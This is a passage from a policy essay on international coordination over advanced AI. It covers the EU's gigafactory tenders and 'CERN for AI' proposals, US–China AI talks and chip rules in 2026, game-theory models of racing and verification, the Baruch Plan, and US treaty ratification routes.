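These statements support more cooperation among middle powers, but they stop well short of Forethought's plan. None of these leaders offered to give up frontier training at home in exchange for a minority share in an American project. South Korea, one of the proposed founders, is paying domestic companies to develop their own models. It might well give up that programme for guaranteed access to better models, but probably not for a vote that matters only when the United States needs it.

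The middle powers could improve their terms by negotiating together, as the Europeans did over Intelsat, but they would first have to agree among themselves on who leads and who gets the work. Three governments that wanted as much European cooperation as possible have just failed to build a fighter aircraft together. Merz, who says he shares that aim, now wants to look for new partners, possibly by joining Britain, Italy and Japan in their fighter project.

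## Europe's plan for a shared AI laboratory

The members of the European Union are probably better placed than any other group of states to pool their AI research. They share a court and a budget, the European Commission can propose laws for all of them, and most of them already belong to CERN. European politicians have talked about a "CERN for AI" since 2024. By late 2026 the EU had not set up such a laboratory, though it had a small research scheme and an unfinished tender for computing sites.

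### How the idea became a tender

The idea of a CERN for AI came from researchers. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, write that for nearly ten years, thousands of scientists have called for one. They compare Europe's position today with its position in the early 1950s, when its best physicists were leaving for the United States and no European country could afford to compete alone.

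In her July 2024 programme for a second term as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does. In February 2025, at a summit in Paris, she announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI from public and private sources. It included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. She also said there that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", but her promise was now mainly to build computing capacity rather than to pool research. A gigafactory rents out computing time and has no research programme of its own.

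The tender for the gigafactories is well behind schedule. The sites were at one point due to be chosen by the end of 2025, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). EuroHPC, the EU's joint body for supercomputers, opened the bidding only on July 30, 2026, with a deadline of November 12. In October, after receiving no bids, it moved the deadline to December 3, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids by then is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies often submit large bids in the last few days. In November EuroHPC extended the deadline for the medium-sized sites to February 4, 2027, and it later extended the deadline for the large ones to December 30, 2026. If these dates hold, it will choose the winners in early 2027 and the sites should open by late 2028.

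The Commission launched the research scheme, Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), in Copenhagen on November 3, 2025. It is a "virtual institute" that coordinates computing time, data and grants for scientists who stay at their own institutions. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) described it as the intended "CERN for AI". Its pilot has €107 million, according to StartupCafe's *UE lansează RAISE, un „institut virtual” de inteligență artificială*. Of this, €75 million is for research networks and doctoral training, and a separate call offers €17 million for research on AI itself. The gigafactories do not exist yet, but the Commission has also set aside €600 million to buy computing time at them.

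In October 2026 the Commission began asking companies and foundations to contribute to RAISE. Google offered $3 million in cloud credits for up to 200 researchers, or $15,000 each if all 200 take part (BOL News, *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud offer $3 million in AI resources*). That would help a biologist run an existing model, but it would not cover training a new one near the frontier.

### Who is paying

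EuroHPC and the participating states will buy computing time from the gigafactories as an "anchor customer", but will not own them. Their guaranteed payments should make it easier for the owners to raise private money. The EU's contribution comes in two phases.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| AI chips per site after both phases | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
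| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

If EuroHPC selects all seven sites, the EU will pay up to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. National governments are supposed to match both sums, which makes €10 billion of public money. The Commission expects companies to add at least €20 billion, for a headline total of €30 billion. e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* reports that the Commission had originally planned twice as much public money, €20 billion.

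The EU has firmly committed only its first €1 billion, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The other €4 billion depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which governments are still negotiating.

National funding is also incomplete. According to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, which relays a report by Politico, 18 of the 27 governments have pledged about €3 billion in total and the other nine have pledged nothing. The Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room for the commitment. France, Denmark, Poland and Czechia pledged €100 million each, which equals the most the EU offers a medium site in the first phase.

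EuroHPC can't pool these pledges and spend them on the best sites. Portugal has authorised €200 million between 2027 and 2033, but only for computing time at a site in Portugal, according to ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026). If another country's bid wins, that money will no longer count towards the total. The government expects Portugal's part of a joint project with Spain to cost €4 billion. Even if Portugal wins and the EU matches its €200 million, public money will cover only a tenth of that cost.

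### A design for an actual laboratory

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, sets out a much more ambitious plan. The laboratory would have one main research site and one to five computing sites. It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That is €10–12 billion a year, close to the roughly €13 billion the EU spends each year on Horizon Europe, its entire research programme.

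The laboratory would study how to make general-purpose AI reliable, and it would build its own systems, aiming eventually to reach the frontier. In-house teams would do the sensitive work. Programme directors would pay universities and companies to do much of the rest, a method borrowed from ARPA, the American defence research agency that built the forerunner of the internet.

The founders would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which have strong AI researchers and could help fund the lab. Full members would vote and could use the most secure models. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. A board of member states, advised by two boards of independent experts, would have final control and could suspend or expel a member that passed on technology without permission.

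Most of the early money would come from the EU, national governments and private partners. Later, the laboratory would also earn money by licensing its models and renting out spare computers. Petropoulos and colleagues accept that €35 billion would not keep it going, because AI chips last about four years. Members would have to replace most of the equipment soon after the first round of funding ran out.

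### What Article 187 avoids

Petropoulos and colleagues would make the laboratory a joint undertaking, a body like EuroHPC in which the EU runs research with states or companies. The legal basis is Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Commission proposes a regulation, and national ministers in the Council can adopt it without ratification by national parliaments. Adoption requires a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population.

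Every state that wanted to join would have to ratify a new treaty. CERN's convention took more than a year to come into force even after its founders had signed it, whereas EuroHPC began work ten months after the Commission proposed it.

The faster route makes the laboratory less independent. The Council could change the laboratory's rules by amending the regulation, but only if the Commission proposed the change. The Commission normally sits on a joint undertaking's governing board, while CERN's council consists only of member states.

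Hiring could be difficult too. EuroHPC had only 36 employees after its 2023 recruitment round and told auditors that specialists were hard to find. Petropoulos and colleagues say that a joint undertaking can offer competitive salaries and that EuroHPC chose its restrictive rules voluntarily, but EuroHPC's founding regulation applies the EU's normal staff rules. A frontier laboratory would probably need the Council to write much broader exceptions into its regulation.

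Article 187 also doesn't speed up funding. A qualified majority can create a joint undertaking, but the EU's long-term budget needs the agreement of every member state. A government that lost the vote on creating the laboratory could therefore still hold up the budget that would pay for it.

### What CAIRNE says is missing

Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words" when it compares its schemes to CERN. They list six features that they believe made CERN successful. The Commission's two schemes have almost none of these features, and the design by Petropoulos and colleagues has only some.

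| Feature of CERN | Centre for Future Generations' design | Gigafactories | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| States founded it by treaty | No, an EU regulation | No, an EU regulation and contracts | No, part of an EU research programme |
| Only public money, and no control by industry or the Commission | Control by states, but some private money | Industry leads and pays most of the cost | The Commission leads, and companies contribute |
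| Each state sends a scientist and an official to the council | A board of states and two boards of experts | No common council of this kind | Long-term governance undecided |
| Stable money for decades | Three years at first | Firm for the first phase only | A pilot |
| People and equipment in one place | One main research site, with separate computing sites | Up to seven sites | No site |
| Scientists come from all members and later return home | Partly, through staff and outside teams | Users rent computing time | Networks and doctoral training |

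The description of the Commission's schemes is fair, but these six features may not explain CERN's success. ITER, the fusion project, also has a treaty, public money and a main site, and it is many years late. A treaty on CERN's terms also wouldn't pay for a frontier laboratory, since the design by Petropoulos and colleagues would cost about eight times what CERN's members contribute each year. Treaty status matters most for independence. Researchers would have good reason to want that protection if they might have to publish bad news about a European company's model or a Commission policy.

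According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the Commission estimated that each gigafactory would need at least €4–5 billion, and the tender documents call for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" so that the sites can support themselves financially. Speaking about RAISE, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that Europeans are stronger when they join forces for a common goal (Il Denaro's *IA*). This is a reason to cooperate, but it does not explain why RAISE should do without a building or a permanent staff.

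### Whether Europe needs another institution

Several governments that helped pay for earlier computing projects would rather develop those. EuroHPC has installed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 smaller "AI factories", which cost €2.6 billion and give researchers and small companies computing time and support.

The online edition of the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* replies that the EU limited computing investment to €400 million per factory, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips at the time, while American companies were building clusters of more than 100,000. Europe's most powerful AI factory now has 25,000 advanced processors, according to Agence Europe, but the American companies have expanded as well. Existing programmes may be enough for a university group or a start-up that adapts other people's models, but they are not enough to train a frontier model.

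It is unclear who would use the new computers. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* cites interviews in which people in the industry say that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They put demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running finished models, whereas the tender calls for an equal split. These claims are second-hand and come from companies that would benefit from easier terms, but they are consistent with the small number of European firms that train large models. A laboratory would avoid the problem by using most of its computers itself.

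Chatham House, a research institute in London, argues that a CERN for AI could be useful without matching the AI companies. An international laboratory could specialise in safety and produce what private firms have little reason to fund, such as public tests of a model's reliability and tools for auditors. As an intergovernmental organisation, it would be better protected from political pressure than a national laboratory. Like the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described, it would need its own computers and access to the companies' best models.

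That would be cheaper than building frontier systems, but the laboratory would depend on firms that are mostly American and have no general duty to share what they know. Chatham House adds that safety researchers might learn more by working inside those firms, and that the laboratory could prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary". A European safety laboratory's computers would therefore be of little use unless it had a legal right to inspect models or something valuable to offer the firms in return for access.

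### What shrank the plan

The plan shrank mainly because of a lack of money. Planned public spending on the gigafactories fell by half, and the EU's firm commitment of €1 billion is about 3% of what Petropoulos and colleagues wanted for their laboratory. The delays are also direct evidence of funding problems. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) states that the medium sites got more time so that governments could finish their budget procedures. Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" and said that member states had asked for more time to organise funding and contracts.

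The second obstacle is that governments want a share of the project at home, which explains the plan's division into seven sites better than its size. The Commission had expected four or five bidders, but 77 projects came forward, for 60 locations. Governments will pay something towards a site they can show their own voters, but few seem willing to pay for one abroad. Seven sites spread the benefits more widely than one laboratory would, but they also divide the money. The two obstacles are hard to separate, because a larger common budget would have reduced the need for national contributions.

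The lack of a lead company also helps explain why private investors hesitate, though not why governments have pledged so little. In the United States, a frontier company can fill a very large data centre with its own work. The Spanish bid brings together the national and Catalan governments, a bank, a construction group, a telephone company and one AI firm, Multiverse Computing, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Those partners can build and finance a site but will need to find customers for it.

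The legal form was the smallest obstacle, because EuroHPC already existed. The EU extended its powers to cover gigafactories at the beginning of 2026, about six months before the bidding opened.

However, a shortage of money does not fully explain why the EU chose computing sites over a laboratory, because von der Leyen had already made that choice in February 2025, when she was still promising a €20 billion fund. The next EU budget will be a better test of this explanation. She now says that Europe needs at least €500 billion of investment for "tech sovereignty" and has promised to propose how to finance it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. National leaders will discuss AI again on February 5, 2027. If they eventually agree on a much larger budget and still spend it on separate national sites, a shortage of money will no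 longer explain why Europe has no shared laboratory.

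## Agreement between the United States and China

A European laboratory, or any other coalition of democracies, would leave out China, whose AI developers are closest to the American ones. An agreement to limit or govern AGI development everywhere would need China's consent. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They have started talks but have not agreed to limit what either country builds.

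### Why rivals refuse a deal that would help both

A government may reject a deal that would benefit it because its rival would benefit more. In a 1988 article, the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states worry about such relative gains because a partner could later use its advantage against them. Suppose each country gets a payoff of 1 without a deal, while a deal would give the United States 5 and China 2. If Chinese leaders subtract half a point for every point of American advantage, they will value the deal at 0.5, which is less than the 1 they get without it, and refuse.

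Fear of cheating can ruin even an equal deal. In this table, again with invented numbers, each country promises to limit its AI development and then decides whether to keep the promise or race. The first number in each cell is the American payoff.

| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States limits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China keeps its promise, the United States gets 3 for limiting and 5 for racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 for limiting and 1 for racing. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both limited.

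The table assumes that winning the race is safe. Suppose instead that a country racing alone has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI, with a payoff of −10 if that happens. The expected payoff for racing alone then drops from 5 to 2 (80% of 5, minus 20% of 10). A real loss of control would also hurt the other country, but this example changes only one payoff for simplicity.

Each country now does best by limiting if the other limits (a payoff of 3 against 2) and by racing if the other races (1 against 0). Cooperation has become stable because neither side gains by breaking the deal alone, but racing is also stable. Robert Jervis used the same game, the stag hunt, in a 1978 article on why states that want peace still arm against each other.

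The two governments will agree not to race only if each believes a loss of control is fairly likely. With these numbers, each must put the chance above about 13%, because below that, racing alone is worth more than 3. If China puts the chance at 20% and the United States puts it at 5%, the United States will still race. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, so the US government may not meet this condition.

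Each government must also expect the other to keep its promise. If *p* is the chance that it will, the average payoff is 3*p* for limiting and *p* + 1 for racing, so limiting is better only when *p* is above one half. Trust would stop mattering only if the fear were strong enough to make racing together seem worse than losing the race (a payoff below 0). Each country would then limit its development whatever the other did, and neither would need a treaty.

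### What inspections add and what they reveal

Verification can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, early enough for the other country to start racing too, so that both get 1. In the original table, a country that cheats then gets 5 − 4*d* on average. If inspectors catch more than half of all cheating, that is less than the 3 it gets when both countries keep the deal. Good inspections could therefore sustain a deal even between governments that saw no danger in AI.

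Where governments do fear losing control, inspections reduce the trust they need. Limiting becomes the better choice when a government's confidence in the other, *p*, is above (1 − *d*)/2, where *d* is the share of cheating that inspectors catch. If inspectors catch 60% of cheating, the threshold is 20%, compared with 50% without inspections. But inspectors have to discover a secret training run before it produces AGI, because after that the cheating government would already have won.

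Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring good enough to expose cheating often reveals secrets that a rival could use in a war, so there may be no level of monitoring that both sides would accept. An inspector checking what models a data centre is training might also learn how a company trains them, or where an attack would do the most damage.

The United States and the Soviet Union partly avoided this problem in their 1972 agreements on missiles. Each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so no inspector had to enter either country. Satellites can also photograph a large data centre, and the size of its power supply roughly indicates how many chips it holds, but neither shows what the chips are computing. An AI agreement would need people or monitoring devices inside the building, so the two governments would have to bargain over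 the inspections as well as the limits. The leading country would have more secrets to lose, and the other might suspect that the inspections were meant to keep it behind.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. That March, a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. Its writers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors alone could police plants under national control.

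Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. The authority would own or manage everything that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the system was working.

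Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed almost the reverse order. States would sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months of its taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. In 1947 the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspections of plants that states had declared, but Western governments considered these inspections too weak.

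Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to open its mines and plants while the United States kept its bombs. Gromyko proposed that the United States disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. Meanwhile, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and Stalin's crash programme, begun in August 1945, continued with help from spies.

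On December 30, 1946, the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The victory was only nominal, since the plan could not work without Soviet participation. In June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the majority's plan, and in August 1949 it tested its first atomic bomb.

Historians disagree about whether better terms could have succeeded. Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) emphasises the overconfidence of American officials, who saw little reason to compromise because they expected their monopoly to last for many years. Acheson thought Baruch's attack on the veto was a mistake, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway concludes that Stalin wanted his own bomb and that no likely American offer would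 have changed his mind. Barton Bernstein, in a 1974 article, found that neither government would take the risks the other needed it to take.

Holloway's view has stronger evidence, since he could use Soviet sources that were closed to earlier historians. But nobody can be sure how Stalin would have answered a more generous offer, because he never received one. China is also in a better position than the Soviet Union was in 1946, because its developers already have advanced models and an agreement would not require it to stop before it had any. An American president would still have to give up part of a lead, which was hard even in 1946, when the government owned the technology.

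### Three summits in 2026

At their summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety. The Biden administration had held one round in Geneva two years earlier. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials believe such talks can teach Washington about China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. China could learn the same about the United States, so both governments have a selfish reason to keep talking.

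Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the talks in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent called the wider meeting on trade and AI "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

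After the summit, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet again by November. The White House did not explain which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

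The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but two days later the Chinese Foreign Ministry was still calling the technology artificial intelligence. The governments also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Guo Jiakun, the ministry's spokesman, said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for a global system of AI governance (Sputnik, September 2026).

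Before the third summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared tests would be useful even without a treaty, because governments that measure a danger the same way are more likely to agree on how large it is.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account relayed by Global Times (2026), Xi said that the countries should work together against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. Bessent said on television the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*,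 2026).

These accounts are consistent, but only the American one mentions the military. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the understanding. It is also unclear what counts as involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve the whole operation. President Biden and Xi made a narrower but better-documented promise in November 2024. They agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that in their published accounts.

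Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and would work on "reasonable" regulation. He has not said what the guardrails are. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", which suggests that he may still see the original payoff table.

UDN reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, but it is unclear whether it took place. The incident channel also seems less advanced than the September announcements suggested. In November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore a way for the two countries to notify each other, with its scope and operation still unsettled.

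As of early December, Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) gives the dates as December 14–15. The summit will probably produce little on AI, because the United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern the technology, and the two presidents still have to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027.

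### The chip rules of November 16

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent time on American chips in data centres in other countries. The new rules aim to stop that. China's government threatened countermeasures the next day. Its strongest leverage is its control of minerals that American industry needs, including rare earths, gallium and germanium.

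The rules on direct sales are looser. Chinese buyers can still get Nvidia's H200 with a licence. Bessent says few have ordered it because China is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind.

Export controls could help an agreement or prevent one. A United States with a secure lead would lose less if China cheated, so it could risk accepting limits, and it could offer to relax the controls in exchange for an agreement. But if the United States expects to win the race, it has less reason to stop. Chinese leaders may also see the controls as an attempt to make China lose permanently, although Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, denies that the United States wants the "strangulation" of China.

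Export controls may also make verification harder. Inspectors could estimate a country's computing power fairly well from sales records if nearly all its chips came from a few foreign suppliers. If Chinese companies make their own chips, outsiders will lose that source of information. American officials rarely mention this drawback, which applies even if the controls succeed in slowing China down.

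Both governments have so far kept the chip dispute out of their safety talks. Bessent says the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition", and China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips. That separation may not last under the new Congress. On December 3, senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how restricted chips had reached China, according to City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes an analyst who expects Democrats to press for stricter controls. That pressure would make it harder for Trump to trade chips for Chinese promises on AI.

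### A channel is not a coalition

The two countries have agreed on a way for officials to exchange information. This does not bind them as a coalition would, since neither government has accepted a limit on training, given inspectors access to a data centre or promised to share a model. In the payoff example, talks might raise each side's trust in the other a little, but they do not help either side detect cheating.

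Even as a channel, the AI arrangement is much less developed than the military ones. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a Chinese–American working group on crisis communications met in Washington on November 2–3, and another, on avoiding dangerous encounters, met in Shanghai on November 18–20. These groups have set subjects and meet regularly. An AI channel would need at least a list of reportable incidents and an office in each country always ready to answer.

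Journalists have compared the AI channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline was useful, but the first treaty limiting long-range missiles took another nine years. Either country can also refuse to use a channel during a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from the US defense secretary.

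The AI channel is still worth setting up before any treaty. If an AI system attacked Chinese networks from an American data centre, Chinese officials might assume the US government had ordered it. A quick, credible explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation, and setting up the channel would not require either country to slow its AI development.

### The wider forums

China wants global bodies to have a bigger role. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Li presented it partly as a way to keep a few countries and companies from monopolising AI. At the Foreign Ministry briefing in September 2026, a foreign reporter said that what seems to be the same body had recently been founded, and asked whether China had now accepted the narrower American focus on safety and incident warnings. Guo repeated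 China's support for the United Nations and said China would also keep talking to Washington.

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives all member states a place to discuss policy, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can set binding rules, and the panel does not cover military AI. The panel could still help indirectly if American and Chinese officials disagree strongly about how likely a loss of control over AI is, because a scientific estimate that both accept might bring their views closer.

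The United States opposes giving international bodies real power over AI. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. A year later he wrote that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control". Trump used similar language at the November 2026 summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, though he also said AI needed watching. He seems to object mainly to multilateral control, since he is willing to discuss rules directly with Xi.

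States without frontier AI companies want a say in rules that others are writing. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries had no part in any of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations. Many developing countries also want computing power, training and models that work in their own languages. China's proposal appeals to them because it offers help with development as well as rules. The proposal would also give China influence over the rules, so poorer states have reason to ask for computing power and training before they commit their votes.

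Richer states have other concerns. According to UDN, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement on November 25, 2026, supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations. Elbalad News (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, quotes a Beijing-based economist who says European states do not want to be left out of talks on AI governance, even though they are not leading developers. The Dutch foreign minister also rejected a US bill to tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment, saying his own country should decide on such controls. ASML gives the Netherlands more bargaining power than most states have, but not enough to make the United States or China accept a limit on training.

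### Leaving China out of a first coalition

Forethought's plan would begin with the United States and eight allies and try to bring China in later. Secrecy is one of the main reasons to start this way, because few American officials would share a joint laboratory's methods and models with China. Allies could also agree faster, since many already exchange intelligence and none expects to fight the others. Once they had a working system and a large share of the world's best chips, they could offer China access on terms it might find hard to refuse.

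Supporters of this approach also doubt that China would obey an agreement. China's courts and press are not independent, so a lawsuit or a journalist would be unlikely to reveal a secret project to outsiders. Inspections could partly address this doubt, since they are meant for rivals who do not trust each other. But China would have to admit the inspectors, and the Baruch Plan failed largely over the conditions for admitting them.

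The main argument against leaving China out is that it would keep racing. Members that accepted limits would then get the worst payoff in the table, 0 to China's 5, and would soon abandon the limits. A coalition that spoke openly of winning could also persuade Chinese leaders to spend more on AI. And if the danger is losing control of AI, an accident in Shenzhen could hurt the coalition's members as much as one in California.

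A coalition without China could plausibly slow down a little and still stay ahead if it had most of the world's best chips and a large lead, but an outsider may catch up. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. China stayed out and tested its first bomb in October 1964. The treaty survived because China was far behind the two largest nuclear powers, whereas in AI it is already in second place.

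Critics of excluding China at first add that it would be unlikely to join later on terms it had no part in writing. Defenders point to CERN and other bodies that started small and grew. But the countries that later joined CERN were not military rivals of its members, and China would probably demand the rights of a founder, which the founders would then have to share.

Whether a coalition should include China depends on the coalition's purpose. Allies that only wanted to build AGI together could leave China out, and would probably have to. A coalition meant to limit AGI development would eventually need China, because its limits would hold only while China was behind. Some governments might try to build AGI in an allied laboratory while negotiating a separate agreement with China on limits. China would have little reason to accept those limits unless they also applied to the allied laboratory.

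## Ratification, timing and the order of steps

Governments that agreed on a coalition's terms would still need to ratify the treaty, which means getting the domestic approval that makes a signed treaty binding on a state. This adds to the time a coalition needs, and people who expect AGI within a few years doubt that any coalition could be ready before AGI arrives.

### Two-level games

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments and also with the legislators, agencies and interest groups at home who can refuse to carry out the result. Putnam calls all the agreements that the domestic side would approve its "win-set". A deal is possible only where the win-sets of all the parties overlap.

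Suppose the United States and its allies are negotiating the American share of votes in a joint AGI project. The allies' parliaments would accept any share up to 55%. A majority of the US Senate would accept anything above 45%, but two-thirds of senators would agree only to a share above 52%. If ratification requires a simple majority, the negotiators can choose any share between 45% and 55%. If it requires two-thirds, the range shrinks to 52–55%, which is better for the Americans. But if opponents of the project persuade enough senators to insist on 60%, no share would be acceptable to both sides.

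American negotiators have used this kind of pressure. During talks on the Panama Canal in the 1970s, the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. In 1978 the Senate approved each of the two canal treaties by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than required.

Putnam also distinguishes between two ways of breaking a promise. Voluntary defection is cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and inspectors can catch it. Involuntary defection happens when a leader intends to keep a promise but cannot get it approved, which inspectors can't prevent. From January 2027 a Republican president will face a Democratic Congress, so even a foreign government that trusted Trump would have reason to doubt that he could get an agreement approved.

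Approval in Putnam's sense can be informal and undemocratic. One of his examples is the Japanese military's influence over the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Xi Jinping may need the cooperation of China's armed forces and AI companies, even though he has no Senate to persuade. Similarly, an American president who promised allies copies of a model would depend on the company that owned it.

Foreign bargaining can also help a leader at home. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices, a step Congress had long resisted, while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. Putnam found that each promise already had powerful supporters inside the government that made it, but they had been losing the domestic argument until the summit helped them win. An American president might likewise win votes for an AGI agency if it came with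 a guaranteed supply of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment. But by Putnam's account, foreign pressure works only where a substantial group at home already wants the policy.

### Three American routes

The United States could join a coalition in three main ways. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, explains the legal differences.

| Route | Who must approve | What it can do | How a later president can leave |
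|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Bind the country, though Congress may have to pass laws to carry it out | Usually alone in practice, though the law is unsettled |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority of both houses, with 60 senators usually needed to end debate | Bind the country, with the necessary domestic rules in the same law | Alone, according to the Justice Department, unless the law restricts it |
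| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | Use only the powers and money he already has | Alone |

Estimates cited by Mulligan suggest that more than 90% of American international agreements avoid the treaty procedure. The middle route, approval by ordinary law, is more practical for a controversial project. In 1993 the Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement by 61 votes to 38, which was enough for a law but too few for a treaty. Congress had also agreed to vote on the whole package without amending it, a procedure that dates from 1974. According to Putnam, Congress adopted that procedure after its refusal to carry out part of an earlier trade deal had made foreign partners wary. A similar law for AI could reassure allies before talks began, but the Senate would have to pass it first.

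If everyone votes, a treaty will need the support of at least 11 Republican senators in the new Congress, the same number as a veto override. Congress can create a national agency over a president's objections, but it can't make him negotiate a treaty. The Supreme Court has said that only the president can negotiate treaties. American membership of a coalition therefore depends on Trump's consent until January 2029, unless he leaves office early.

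An executive agreement is much faster but much weaker. A president could use one to exchange information with allies or coordinate existing programmes, but would have trouble using one to ban private training runs. Mulligan notes that no court has ruled that executive agreements can replace treaties for every purpose.

### Promises that later presidents undid

President Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months. He signed it on October 30, 2023, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

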